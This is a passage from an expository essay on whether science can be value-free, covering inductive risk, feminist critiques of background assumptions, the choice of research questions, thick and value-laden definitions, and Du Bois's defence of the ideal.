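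Brown replies that Henschen confuses uncertainty with inductive risk, which also depends on the consequences of an error, and errors at different stages can have different consequences. Henschen is right about the simplest case, in which every error matters only because it might lead a ministry to set the wrong limit for dioxin. The ministry then needs only the final probability, provided that someone can calculate it. Brown's reply applies when an early error has effects of its own. For instance, if the classification system the 1990 panel used misses real tumours, pathologists who adopt it will make the same mistake with other chemicals.

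Henschen also argues that the regress of probabilities is harmless because scientists in practice do not worry about the uncertainty of their uncertainty estimates. Brown answers that scientists do not usually hedge and defer either, so defenders of deferral cannot appeal to what scientists usually do. Finally, Henschen separates value judgments from pragmatic considerations, and thinks scientists can avoid only the value judgments. A laboratory that tests 50 rats per dose because it has no room for more has a practical reason, not a moral one. But the small group makes toxicologists more likely to miss a small effect, and the public bears that risk whatever the reason for the choice. Brown counts practical considerations as non-epistemic values too.

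Cassini (2022) defends the ideal for computer simulations. He uses Bayesian methods, in which scientists start with a "prior" probability and revise it as evidence comes in. On his account, any influence of values on the earlier choices ends up in the starting probabilities, which matter less as evidence accumulates. Suppose one toxicologist starts with a 0.5 probability that a chemical causes cancer and another starts with 0.1, and each new study's result is nine times as probable if the chemical does cause cancer. After one study they are at 0.9 and 0.5, after two at about 0.99 and 0.9, and after three both are close to 0.99. They converge, but if each study takes two years and costs $3 million, a regulator may have to act after the first. Brown likewise says that much of scientific practice takes place in the short to medium run. More studies also wouldn't help if pathologists misread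 the slides in the same way each time.

Another defence is that the whole problem comes from significance tests. Brian MacGillivray took this view of risk assessment in 2019, and gave good reasons to distrust such tests there. In their reply, *Comment* (2020), Hicks, P. D. Magnus and Jessey Wright grant that his criticisms succeed against some formulations of the argument, but hold that inquiry involves unavoidable trade-offs whichever method scientists use. The dioxin case supports this, because the pathologists had to classify the borderline slides of rat livers before anybody could apply any statistical method.

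### Where the argument does not reach

Douglas limits her conclusion to research in which scientists can foresee non-epistemic consequences of their errors. She argues that physicists studying the coherence of atom beams, for example, don't need to consult social values, because their errors would hurt nobody outside the field. Neither do scientists who have practically no chance of being wrong. Results that will probably be useful some day in ways nobody can yet predict fall in between, and she would judge these case by case.

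The argument therefore refutes the claim that the ideal holds for all of science, but not an ideal restricted to research without foreseeable victims. Douglas expects such research to become rarer because funders increasingly want applications, though she gives no figures. Defenders who accept the restriction would keep the ideal for much of astronomy and pure mathematics but lose it for toxicology, where people most want impartial answers.

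*The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* (2022) objects from the opposite side that Douglas concedes too much. It argues that she shares a central assumption with the ideal's defenders, that non-epistemic values never properly determine what counts as evidence for a hypothesis. She does agree with Hempel that once scientists have fixed their data and background assumptions, values have no bearing on how well the data support a hypothesis. If the ideal covered only that relation of support, her argument would not refute it. But most versions also cover the gathering of evidence, which includes the pathologists' tumour counts. A defender who gives up that part of the ideal has to admit that the data everyone else relies on may already depend on somebody's view of which mistake is worse.

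## Background assumptions and the feminist case studies

Hempel and Douglas took scientists' background assumptions as given when they kept values out of the relation between evidence and hypothesis. The philosopher Helen Longino examined those assumptions in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990). She argued that data support a hypothesis only given assumptions that connect the two, and that these assumptions may carry values nobody has noticed. Philosophers call this the gap argument, because the assumptions fill a gap between data and theory.

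Suppose that workers who handle a solvent develop liver cancer twice as often as office staff at the same firm. These figures support the hypothesis that the solvent causes cancer if the two groups are otherwise alike. A toxicologist who assumes that factory workers drink heavily may read the same figures as evidence about alcohol. He may have learned this belief growing up, not from a survey, and if his colleagues share it, nobody is likely to ask for one. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, explains why such gaps between data and hypotheses are common. The two usually differ in content, as when the data are correlations and the hypothesis asserts a cause, so no purely formal rule connects them.

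Intemann (2005), in *Feminism, Underdetermination, and Values in Science*, distinguishes two versions of the gap between evidence and theory. The first goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who held that a hypothesis predicts nothing observable by itself. To test Newton's laws against the movements of the planets, astronomers must also make assumptions about how many planets there are and how the atmosphere bends light. The second is underdetermination, in which several incompatible hypotheses fit all the evidence scientists have so far. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that even all possible evidence would not decide between the hypotheses, but the gap argument does not need it.

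### Man the hunter, woman the gatherer

Longino's best-known example comes from the study of human evolution. In the 1960s many anthropologists thought that hunting had made us human. In their view, men made tools to kill and butcher animals, and hunting in groups favoured planning, cooperation and language. In the 1970s Sally Slocum, Nancy Tanner and Adrienne Zihlman proposed that women's gathering had done at least as much. On their account, women who had to feed children invented sticks for digging and slings for carrying, and needed to cooperate and communicate as much as hunters did.

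Anthropologists who emphasized hunting and those who emphasized gathering had the same fossils and chipped stones. Whether the stones are evidence of hunting or of gathering depends on whether anthropologists assume that people used them to hunt or to cut up plants. The record is also skewed toward stone, since wood and animal skin rot. Elliott notes that feminist anthropologists traced the emphasis on hunting to their colleagues' value-laden assumptions, because the evidence did not establish which activity had mattered more.

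Some of these assumptions could be tested. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, Richard Lee found in the 1960s that plants, mostly gathered by women, made up well over half of the diet by weight. In 1981 Lawrence Keeley and Nicholas Toth examined stone flakes about 1.5 million years old from Koobi Fora in Kenya under a microscope. Some had traces of cutting meat, and others of working wood or cutting soft plants. So evidence could favor one account over the other, although Longino's discussion suggested otherwise. But the traces can't show whether a man or a woman used a flake. To answer that, anthropologists rely on present-day foragers, and so must also assume that early humans divided their work in a similar way.

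How present-day foragers divide their work has itself become controversial. In *The Myth of Man the Hunter* (2023), a team that included the biological anthropologist Cara Wall-Scheffler started from 391 foraging societies and found explicit accounts of hunting for 63. Women hunted in 50 of these, or 79%. The team could tell whether women set out to hunt or hunted only when a chance arose in 41 of the 50, and in 36 they set out to hunt. Among the 45 societies with data on the size of game, women hunted large game in 15 and game of every size in two more.

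In 2024 Vivek Venkataraman and a large group of specialists on foragers replied that the team had chosen a biased sample and made many coding errors. They agreed that women sometimes hunt, but argued that men do most of the hunting and that every known foraging society of recent times has a division of labour by gender.

The dispute depends partly on how to interpret records that don't mention women hunting. Earlier anthropologists, many of them men who talked mainly to men, may have missed it. Or they may have mentioned it because it was unusual, in which case societies with a record of it are over-represented among the 63. If no women hunted in the other 328 societies, the share of societies where women hunt would be 13% instead of 79%. Neither percentage measures how much women hunt, because a society where women join one hunt in fifty counts the same as one where they join half. The count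 refutes the claim that women never hunt, but it does not show that men and women hunt equally.

### Explanations of female orgasm

In *The Case of the Female Orgasm* (2005), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd reviewed 21 evolutionary explanations of why women have orgasms. Twenty of them treated orgasm as an adaptation, a trait that spread because it helped women have more surviving offspring. According to one popular version, orgasm strengthens the bond between a couple and so keeps the father around to help with the children.

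That explanation works only if women regularly have orgasms during intercourse. Lloyd checked this against 32 surveys from more than seventy years of sex research. They showed that only about a quarter of women often had an orgasm from intercourse without other stimulation, and 5% to 10% never had orgasms at all. Many biologists had assumed that women respond as men do, for whom orgasm and reproduction usually go together. Lloyd also criticised the evidence for the idea that orgasm draws sperm into the womb. One woman had supplied most of the samples in a central part of the study behind it.

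Lloyd preferred the remaining explanation, which the anthropologist Donald Symons had proposed in 1979. Male and female embryos begin with the same tissues, so selection for orgasm in men could leave women with the capacity for it, just as selection for nipples in women left men with nipples. Her book turned this by-product account from a marginal idea into a serious contender. But in 2011 Brendan Zietsch and Pekka Santtila studied thousands of Finnish twins and siblings and found no significant correlation between brothers' and sisters' ease of reaching orgasm. They took this as evidence against the by-product account, but Lloyd and two colleagues disputed the inference. Other biologists think that orgasm descends from a reflex that once triggered ovulation, as mating still does in rabbits. In 2019 they reported that rabbits ovulated about 30% less after two weeks on fluoxetine, an antidepressant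 that makes orgasm harder for women.

Feminist values did not determine which side to take in this debate. The primatologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, a feminist, had proposed one of the adaptive explanations that Lloyd rejected. Some readers thought that calling orgasm a by-product belittled women's pleasure, though whether pleasure matters does not depend on how it evolved. Lloyd's case rests on the surveys, which readers can check even if they share none of her politics.

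### Two ways to study divorce

The assumptions are easier to see in research on divorce because two groups of researchers started from different ones. The psychologist Judith Wallerstein, who met divorced families in a clinical setting, described divorce as a trauma and argued that it scars children for life. In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, Anderson (2004) contrasts Wallerstein's work with *Separating Together* (1997), a study by the psychologist Abigail Stewart and four colleagues.

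Researchers who take the traditional approach treat married parents as the standard and measure how much worse divorced families do in areas such as health, income and children's behaviour. Stewart's team objected that this is like measuring the value of hospitals by comparing the health of people inside and outside them. Patients are sicker mostly because they were ill when they arrived. Researchers can allow for the severity of an illness more easily than for the state of a marriage. Even among equally quarrelsome couples, those who divorce differ because they have decided that their problems are too bad to go on.

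The approach also assumes that divorce is a single event with much the same meaning for everyone. Stewart's team saw it as a long process that could bring both loss and personal growth, so they followed families over time. They began without deciding whether divorce was good or bad, since they thought it might free women from oppressive marriages or let husbands abandon their wives. They recruited families from court records instead of clinics. Because more mothers than fathers agreed to take part, they analysed the two groups separately.

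The researchers also asked people how they felt. Seventy per cent of the women thought their personalities had improved since the divorce. Many confirmed the earlier finding that women's incomes fall after divorce, but they were glad to control the money they had. A study that measured only income would have missed these benefits.

Anderson is somewhat too generous in regarding the women's answers as crucial evidence that divorce can be an opportunity for growth. The 70% figure has no comparison group, and many women who stayed married might also say that their personalities had improved over the same years. People who have ended a marriage also have a motive to think well of the decision. The answers do show that many women did not experience divorce only as damage, a fact that Wallerstein's clinical cases could easily have concealed.

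### Are the epistemic values neutral?

Defenders of the value-free ideal can admit that scientists need more than data, and say that epistemic values are enough to choose between theories. Longino disputes this by comparing two lists. The traditional one, from Kuhn, contains accuracy, consistency (within the theory and with other accepted theories), simplicity, breadth of scope and fruitfulness. She assembled the other from the work of feminist scientists and critics:

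- empirical adequacy, which is the same as accuracy;
- novelty, or departure from accepted theories;
- ontological heterogeneity, which means treating different kinds of things as equally real instead of as versions of one standard kind;
- mutuality of interaction, a preference for explanations in which causes influence one another and none is in control;
- applicability to human needs;
- diffusion of power, a preference for research that does not require rare expertise or expensive equipment.

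Longino thinks the items on her list are feminist only insofar as they help to reveal unequal relations between the sexes that other theories hide. She does not claim that women think this way by nature, or that feminists must adopt the list. She argues that the items on the traditional list can have political effects too. One of them, agreement with accepted theories, is a guide to truth only if those theories are true. If they leave women out, a scientist who insists on agreement will leave women out too.

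Longino's example for simplicity comes from economics, where many economists treat a household as if it were a single person, the head, whose interests everyone else shares. This is simpler than a model in which husband and wife want different things and have unequal power, but it hides conflict within families. Longino argues that if both models fit the data equally well, economists may prefer the simpler one on grounds of truth only if they can show that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

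Economists later found data that distinguish the two models. In the late 1970s Britain replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a benefit paid to mothers. The simpler model treats a household as one person, which implies that it should not matter who receives the money. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales found in 1997 that, contrary to this prediction, families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's after the change.

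Steel defines a value as epistemic if it promotes the attainment of truth. This gives him a reply to Longino, because the same value may help people attain truth in one context and not in another. Elliott and Richards, in *An Introduction to Values and Science*, quote his distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic epistemic values. Internal consistency is intrinsic, because a theory that contradicts itself cannot be true. An extrinsic value, such as simplicity on many accounts, only helps people to find truths. For example, toxicologists choosing between a straight line and a complicated curve can test another dose and see which prediction comes closer. If the line does better, simplicity counts as epistemic in that study.

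As Elliott points out, scientists often cannot run such a check in time, but the definition specifies what they would have to show. It also brings Steel closer to Longino than the dispute suggests, since she too thinks that any defence of simplicity holds only for particular contexts. Two items on her list, applicability and diffusion of power, do not conflict with the ideal. She says they bear more on which theories to work on than on which are plausible, and defenders of the ideal already allow values to influence the choice of what to study.

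### Do enter, or should enter?

Even if values often fill the gap, it does not follow that they should. Intemann raises this objection even though she would like to defend feminist science. She considers what it might mean for a value to "fill the gap" and concludes that the gap alone does not refute the ideal on any reading.

The claim that values enter science through background assumptions may mean only that values cause scientists to make certain assumptions. Gregory Pincus, who developed the birth control pill, wanted to limit population growth. On the account Longino uses, he emphasised tests suggesting that the pill might prevent diseases such as breast cancer, and played down its risks to women. Longino thinks a more diverse community would have noticed this. A defender of the value-free ideal can agree, because on this reading people with different values can catch one another's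 bias. Intemann adds that this reading gives feminists no way to say that Pincus's values were worse than theirs, since anti-feminists would contribute just as much diversity.

Values might also break ties between hypotheses with equal support. The philosopher Susan Haack objects that values are the wrong kind of reason for choosing a hypothesis. Someone may think it politically valuable to have more theories about women's part in evolution, but that does not make it more likely that gathering drove the evolution of language.

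The remaining possibility is that a value judgment can give a scientist good reason to count something as evidence. This would refute the ideal, but the gap does not show that value judgments can do this, because factual assumptions may be able to fill it. In the solvent example, the toxicologist needs a survey of how much the workers drink, not a moral view about them. Intemann concludes that critics should look instead to hypotheses that contain a value judgment and to research whose aims are partly moral or political.

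According to Elliott, Justin Biddle argued in 2013 that scientists cannot suspend judgment whenever they lack such a survey, because they constantly face "transient underdetermination", in which the evidence and epistemic values do not yet settle which assumption to adopt. Biddle thinks it is better to let non-epistemic values decide than to stop working.

Biddle is right that research would halt if scientists waited for proof of every assumption, but they can adopt an assumption provisionally. An archaeologist can write "if these flakes are butchering tools" and continue, and no one is harmed if the question stays open for another twenty years. The case for letting values guide the choice of assumption is much stronger when a ministry must decide this month whether to license a solvent, because an assumption about workers' drinking may affect who gets hurt. But that case relies on the same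 duty to consider the consequences of error as the argument from inductive risk, so the gap argument adds little of its own.

### Simply bad science?

An empiricist may say that the biologists who ignored the surveys were just careless, and that better evidence corrected them. This is largely true of Lloyd's case, since the surveys were available and a theory that assumes frequent orgasm during intercourse conflicts with them by anybody's standards. It is also largely true of Wallerstein's sample, because people seen at a clinic are a poor guide to how most people cope with divorce, whatever the researcher thinks of marriage.

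Many biologists relied on an assumption about women that they or their colleagues could have checked in a library. Even researchers who sincerely tried to be impartial may not have checked it, because it seemed like common sense. Feminists had a reason to question it. An empiricist can accept this, since the ideal lets values prompt a question as long as evidence answers it. The cases are therefore a weak objection to the ideal as a norm, but a much stronger one to the idea that a scientist satisfies it by having no political intentions. They also suggest that a scientist who wants to keep values out should look for people likely to dispute her assumptions.

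### Anderson's test

Anderson agrees that the gap argument is not enough, because it does not separate good uses of values from bad ones, and sexists can fill gaps as well as feminists can. She also goes further than feminists usually had. Mills (2006), in *Comments on Anderson*, describes this as a step from holding that values will inevitably play some part in theory choice to holding that they can be a positive thing.

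Opponents of feminist science worry that feminists will dismiss facts that are inconvenient for their politics. Anderson points out that a fact can be inconvenient for a value judgment only if it counts against it. Yet the same opponents often argue that facts cannot support or undermine values. She thinks the real danger is dogmatism, and that people need not hold their values dogmatically. In her example, Diane wants a career in politics, wins office and finds the work hollow and miserable. Diane's feelings are evidence about whether the career is worthwhile for her, because they did not come from her earlier opinion and she would revise them if a colleague showed her that she had misread a victory as a defeat.

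A follower of Weber would answer that Diane has learned the fact that politics makes her miserable but still has to judge how much her misery matters. We can apply Anderson's test, that value judgments must not "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion", without settling this question. Stewart's study passes because, although the team looked for growth after divorce, its methods could have found families who only got worse. Wallerstein's conception of divorce as a trauma also passes, since researchers who look for lasting harm may fail to find it.

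However, a method can favour a result without guaranteeing it, as a loaded die can still land on any face. Some people in Wallerstein's clinical sample might have coped well, so the sample did not guarantee her conclusion. When Anderson criticises that sample, she relies on the ordinary rule against choosing cases by their outcome. A stricter version of her test would require that a study had a fair chance of finding the opposite.

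The answer can then depend on the question. The 2023 survey of foragers could have found that women hunted in few of the societies with records, though its sample may have made that less likely. But because it recorded only whether women hunted in each society, it could not have found that women hunt in most societies but do only a small part of the hunting in each, which is roughly what its critics believe.

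## Values in the choice of questions and concepts

Abigail Stewart's team asked whether divorce could bring growth as well as loss, and so collected evidence that other researchers had not looked for. Most defenders of the value-free ideal accept this because, like Weber, they let values guide the choice of questions. But the choice of questions can affect which conclusions the evidence supports, so letting values guide it may not be harmless.

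### Which truths are worth finding

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that scientists look for significant truths, and that significance depends on people's interests. There are endless truths about a single factory floor, such as the distance between each pair of bolts, and most of them interest nobody. Kitcher's claim is easy to accept for research that people hope to use, but he extended it to pure research. He doubted that truths could be ranked without reference to anybody's interests, for example by counting the most general laws as the most important. He thought that people care about a theoretical question because it connects with other things they have come to care about, and that these interests could have developed differently. He compared scientists to mapmakers. A railway map and a geological map of the same country can both be accurate,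 but no map can show everything, so a mapmaker has to know what the map is for.

Kitcher's argument that choosing questions always involves interests does not refute the value-free ideal. Passengers' needs explain why someone drew a railway map, but they have no bearing on whether it shows the stations in the right order. The argument does weaken the claim that research on "fundamental" questions serves nobody's interests in particular. If he is right, somebody has to decide whose interests count.

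Kitcher's answer was an ideal he called well-ordered science. Research is well ordered if its agenda matches what representative citizens would choose after scientists had explained what each line of research might achieve and the citizens had listened to one another's needs. The same imagined group would set moral limits on research methods and decide how to apply the results. Kitcher did not want people to vote on grant proposals, because voters who know little about a subject may reject research that would help them. The discussion did not have to take place, as long as the real agenda matched its likely outcome.

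In 2002 Patrice Trouiller and colleagues counted 1,393 new drugs marketed between 1975 and 1999, of which only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Even if every study behind these drugs was impartial, a group that included people from the countries where those diseases are common would surely have chosen different research priorities.

The ideal can expose gross neglect, but it is much less useful to a funder who must choose between two reasonable agendas. Thoma (2023), in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, reports that some critics doubt that anyone can know how the imagined discussion would end, or that it would end in agreement. Others object that an agenda is democratic only if people have an actual say in it. Kitcher later suggested taking citizen representatives behind the scenes of research to give their views on questions of value.

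### Honest studies and skewed evidence

Funding decisions can leave a disease unstudied, in which case doctors at least know that they know little about it. Funding decisions can also make a false conclusion look well supported. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. An irregular heartbeat preceded most heart attacks, so many cardiologists around 1980 thought that suppressing it with drugs would save lives.

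Researchers disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years and cost a great deal. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies mostly paid for the short studies. The researchers they funded published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels of the US Food and Drug Administration. Their measure gradually became the usual one, even among researchers without company funding. After one of the funded researchers, R. A. Winkle, found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began to study them more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

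In a large randomised trial reported in 1989, 56 of 730 patients taking one of two of these drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner argue that this could have happened without any corruption. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after companies funded him, and they chose him because of those methods. Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection. To rule out that it works only through unconscious bias, they simulated a community of 20 researchers whose judgment money cannot affect.

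The simulated researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each researcher uses the option she thinks is better, and updates her beliefs on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. Their methods differ, and some exaggerate the drug's success rate. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods exaggerate it by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer learns the methods of someone already there. Researchers who run more trials are more likely to be copied.

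Suppose that four researchers each run 75 trials per round, and that one of them, Ruth, uses a method that makes the drug look better than it is. A newcomer has a one in four chance of learning Ruth's method. If the company pays Ruth to run 100 more trials, she runs 175 of the 400 trials, and the chance rises to about 44%. After newcomers have replaced a few of the researchers, her method may be the usual one, even though no researcher has changed her mind because of money.

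In the simulations, even modest company funding made the community less likely to settle on withholding the drug, and more funding made it less likely still. Funding had no such effect if all researchers used the same method. A public agency could make things worse by rewarding productivity. If it funded anyone who ran more than 75 trials per round, a researcher who ran 60 and got 20 more from the company would qualify, but one who ran 70 without company money would not. The agency helped when it ignored company-funded trials in deciding whom to support.

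The model shows that industrial selection is possible, but not how common it is. The simulated researchers accept one another's results without considering whose methods are reliable. Real cardiologists eventually counted deaths in a large trial, which several industry-funded researchers helped to lead.

A defender of the value-free ideal could correctly say that cardiologists made a scientific mistake, because a regular heartbeat is weak evidence that a patient will live longer. But following the ideal would not have prevented the mistake. The ideal concerns how scientists reason, and every scientist in the field could have followed it while companies made their choices for profit. To judge the drugs well, cardiologists also had to ask who had paid for which kind of study, and which studies nobody had paid for. The ideal allows that question, because the answer affects how strong the evidence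 is.

Well-ordered science might have helped, because patients care more about living longer than about having a regular heartbeat. But Kitcher's citizens learn about research from experts, and in this case the companies' money had influenced who became a leading expert.

### Words that describe and evaluate

The simulated researchers disagree about the drug partly because they count different outcomes as a "success". Many other scientific terms require somebody to decide what is good or bad. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. "Good" is thin, because a person who hears that something is good learns almost nothing else about it. "Cruel" is thick, because a historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion both explains the rebellion and condemns the king.

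Hilary Putnam argued that "cruel" cannot be split into a factual part, "causing great suffering", and a separate judgment that this is wrong. He noted that surgeons caused great suffering before there were anaesthetics without being cruel. A person can also be cruel without causing pain, for example by luring a gifted young person into wasting her talent. Putnam concluded that people cannot tell which new cases count as cruel unless they understand the point of calling something cruel. This is convincing, but understanding a moral outlook does not require sharing it. A historian can learn what a medieval chronicler meant by "dishonourable" and use the word in the same way without thinking any worse of the knights the chronicler condemned.

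Scientists often make such words precise. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines obesity as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30 or more. Applying this definition takes only arithmetic, but as Lewens (2025) points out in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, the WHO's experts said that the purpose of a cut-off was to identify people at high risk of an undesirable state of health. Lewens quotes the philosopher John Dupré's remark that in such cases "the precision is given point by the interest in evaluation". Here, the number 30 matters because being far above it is harmful.

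Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, applies this to whole hypotheses. She calls a claim mixed if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential (about what is good for a person), political or aesthetic value judgment. One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being in three main ways. Some compare how often people have pleasant and unpleasant feelings, some ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, and some ask about strengths such as competence, good relationships and a sense of meaning. To choose one of these measures, a psychologist needs a view about what makes a life go well. The psychologist may never notice having such a view, because she uses the questionnaire that the founders of her research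 programme chose.

Arguments from inductive risk and background assumptions depend on the evidence being incomplete, but mixed claims would remain value-laden even if it were complete. If a psychologist knew everything that a million commuters had felt, thought and done, she would still have to decide which of these facts were about well-being. Her definition also limits what she can find. If she uses a satisfaction questionnaire, she cannot discover that someone who complains about everything is doing well, and if she measures only feelings, she cannot discover that a tormented artist's life is going well.

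### Counting the poor

The definition of poverty affects which households count as poor. Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, have ten households each, and economists know every household's income. Some economists count a household as poor if it cannot afford a basket of necessities that costs $12,000 a year in both countries. Others count it as poor if its income is below 60% of the country's median, the middle income when households are ranked. The World Bank uses a fixed line to measure extreme poverty, while the European Union counts people below 60% of the national median as at risk of poverty.

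| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Household incomes (thousands of dollars) | 11, 15, 18, 30, 38, 42, 50, 60, 80, 100 | 10, 10, 11, 11, 14, 16, 17, 18, 20, 22 |
| Median income | 40 | 15 |
| 60% of median income | 24 | 9 |
| Households that cannot afford the basket | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Households below 60% of the median | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Southland has four times as much poverty as Northland by the fixed basket, but none by the relative measure. The economists disagree because they have different views about why poverty is bad, not because of errors or missing data. The fixed basket suits someone who worries about hunger and cold, while the relative measure suits someone who worries about people being shut out of the ordinary life of their society.

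The definition of poverty also affects claims about causes. If every income in Northland doubles and prices stay the same, the fixed-basket rate falls from 10% to zero, but the relative rate stays at 30% because the median doubles too. The claim that growth reduces poverty in Northland is therefore true under one definition and false under the other. If the government instead transfers $14,000 from the richest household to the poorest, both rates fall, the fixed-basket rate from 10% to zero and the relative rate from 30% to 20%. Alexandrova recommends checking whether the value judgments behind a measure hold up when people disagree about them. An economist who finds the same result under every disputed definition does not need to choose between them.

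### Putting the definition into the claim

When different definitions of poverty give different results, economists can state the definition as a condition: "If poverty means having less than 60% of the median income, doubling every income in Northland does not reduce poverty." A socialist and a free-marketeer can both check this claim and agree that it is true.

Ernest Nagel gave the best-known defence of this approach in *The Structure of Science*. He distinguished characterising judgments from appraising ones. A physiologist characterises an animal as anaemic if it has far fewer red blood cells than is normal for its species. She appraises its condition if she adds that anaemia is bad for the animal. Nagel argued that she can make the characterising judgment without the appraising one, and that social scientists can do the same with words like "cruel", even if they find it harder in practice.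 Similarly, an economist who counts the households below $24,000 in Northland characterises them as poor by a stated standard, and can leave others to judge whether the standard is good.

Alexandrova objects that scientists must still choose which definition to put after the "if". They could use whatever their community means by well-being, but people within a community disagree, and any way of settling this relies on values. They could study every definition, but there are far too many. Besides the three that psychologists use, some traditions hold that well-being consists in knowing God or in a meditative state.

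Scientists could instead ask philosophers or elected officials to choose the definition. Alexandrova replies that such choices come up throughout a study, not just at the start. Researchers on child well-being, for instance, have to decide what counts as healthy parental involvement. She also argues that leaving the choice to others wastes what scientists know. Developmental psychologists learned from studying orphans in institutions how much attachment matters to children, and this knowledge helps them choose a good definition of child well-being.

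These replies show that somebody has to choose a definition and that scientists should often help to choose it, but not that the conditional claim itself contains a value judgment. If psychologists convince a ministry that secure attachment is part of child well-being, they can still state this definition in every report. A psychologist who decides which conditional claims to test is choosing a question, so the ideal allows her to consult her values. The conditions can become very long, though, and few readers will look up a study's definition of "healthy involvement".

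Readers and officials also tend to forget that a finding depends on the definition used. A newspaper will report that growth does not reduce poverty, and a minister may repeat it, without saying how poverty was defined. Sometimes the scientists forget that they have made a choice. Alexandrova calls this "inattention" and gives the example of a UK Treasury economist who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" She calls it "imposition" when scientists apply a conception of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Stating the definition is a good remedy for inattention, but it does not prevent imposition, since a government can act on an openly stated definition that most of its citizens reject.

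### When scientists argue for a definition

Lewens accepts much of the case for conditional claims. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Public Health England at first counted every death after a positive test as a COVID-19 death, even if the person had died months later, partly to avoid undercounting. It later reported deaths within 28 days of a positive test. Concern for public health influenced the definition, but once the agency had settled on one, it could establish that thirty people had died of COVID-19 in a particular month without an ethical argument.

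But Lewens thinks that this does not keep values out of science, because scientists sometimes argue for a definition as part of their research. His example comes from conservation biology, where the definition of a species can affect how much protection animals receive. Until 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature listed African elephants as one vulnerable species. It then recognised two species, and listed the forest elephant as critically endangered and the savanna elephant as endangered. There was good genetic evidence for this change, and Lewens does not claim that concern for elephants caused it.

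He does find an explicit appeal to values in a 2012 paper by Richard Frankham and colleagues, who asked which definition of a species conservation biologists should use. One definition puts animals in the same species if they can breed successfully with each other. Another defines species as the smallest groups with a common ancestry that biologists can tell apart. Frankham's team warned against the second definition. When people break up an animal's habitat, the isolated populations are small, so chance changes in their genes can soon make them distinguishable. If biologists then class them as separate species, conservationists will hesitate to bring in mates from outside, and the animals will suffer from inbreeding. A definition that is too broad, on the other hand, may encourage conservationists to mate animals from very different environments, whose young may be badly adapted to either.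 The team recommended defining species by successful breeding, arguing that definitions in conservation biology should "maximise conservation benefits".

Lewens argues that values are part of the evidence for this conclusion, and that this is not wishful thinking, because facts about inbreeding could prove the team wrong. A defender of the ideal can restate the conclusion as a conditional, that if the aim is to conserve biodiversity, biologists should define species by successful breeding. This is the kind of advice about means that Weber wanted economists to give ministers. Lewens expects some readers to object that the paper is not really science. He replies that scientists wrote it for a scientific journal, and that a defender who counts only purely empirical work as science makes the ideal true by definition. His reply is fair, so defenders should limit the ideal to descriptive claims,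 such as claims about whether two populations can interbreed, and admit that scientists also publish recommendations, which need a different standard.

### Whose definitions get measured

Thoma's objection concerns the definitions that nobody uses. The Consumer Price Index, Britain's most widely used measure of inflation, follows the prices of about 700 goods. The Office for National Statistics weights households by their share of total spending, so richer households count for more. If one household spends £9,000 a month and its prices rise by 4%, while another spends £1,000 and its prices rise by 14%, inflation is 5% when weighted by spending and 9% when the two households count equally. Anti-poverty campaigners have complained that the index understates the inflation the poorest households face, and that its basket includes too few of the cheap goods they buy, such as supermarkets' own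 brands.

The statistics office explains its method on its website, so anyone can restate its figure as a conditional claim. Thoma argues that this transparency is not enough. People who share the values behind the index can use official statistics to criticise the government, but the campaigners have to rely on anecdotes. She calls this epistemic inequality, and thinks it would remain even if a perfectly democratic process had chosen the index. She compares it to a family that votes on where to go on holiday using a brochure about ice cream. The child who wants to swim may lose the vote fairly, but she should at least be able to find out which places have a beach. Thoma also thinks Kitcher's well-ordered science does not go far enough, because it would match research to the values that emerge from a discussion and could leave the losing side without evidence.

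Thoma's remedy is to publish several indicators side by side, or to let people adjust the weights themselves. This is still close to making conditional claims, since each indicator measures inflation under one definition of the cost of living. Her argument is about how many definitions a public body ought to cover. But collecting prices is expensive, and the statistics office cannot measure inflation under every definition. If it leaves out the cheapest brands, campaigners whose definition includes them will have no figures to use, however clearly they state that definition.

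## The case for keeping the ideal

Campaigners who lack figures on the prices poor households pay are at a disadvantage against people whose values the official price index reflects. Concern for such citizens can also be a reason to want value-free science, because if scientists' own values affect what the public learns, people with other values lose some of their power to govern themselves.

### Experts and citizens

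The American sociologist and civil rights leader W. E. B. Du Bois held a similar view. In 1896 the University of Pennsylvania hired him to survey the Black residents of a Philadelphia district. He wanted such research to help reformers, but he did not want their aims to influence the findings. Bright (2017) reconstructs his reasons in *Du Bois’ Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal*. Du Bois thought that the immediate aim of science is truth, and that by finding the truth scientists serve its mediate aim of helping people make good policy.

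Du Bois defended the ideal partly because he thought science could guide policy in a democracy only if voters trusted it, and that they would not trust researchers who seemed to want anything besides discovering and publishing the truth. Suppose a survey finds that landlords overcharge Black tenants, and also that the district has a high crime rate. A researcher who wants better housing may be tempted to leave out the crime figures because her opponents will use them. Once somebody notices, readers have reason to doubt her figures on rent too. Du Bois objected to this kind of selective reporting even in people whose politics he shared.

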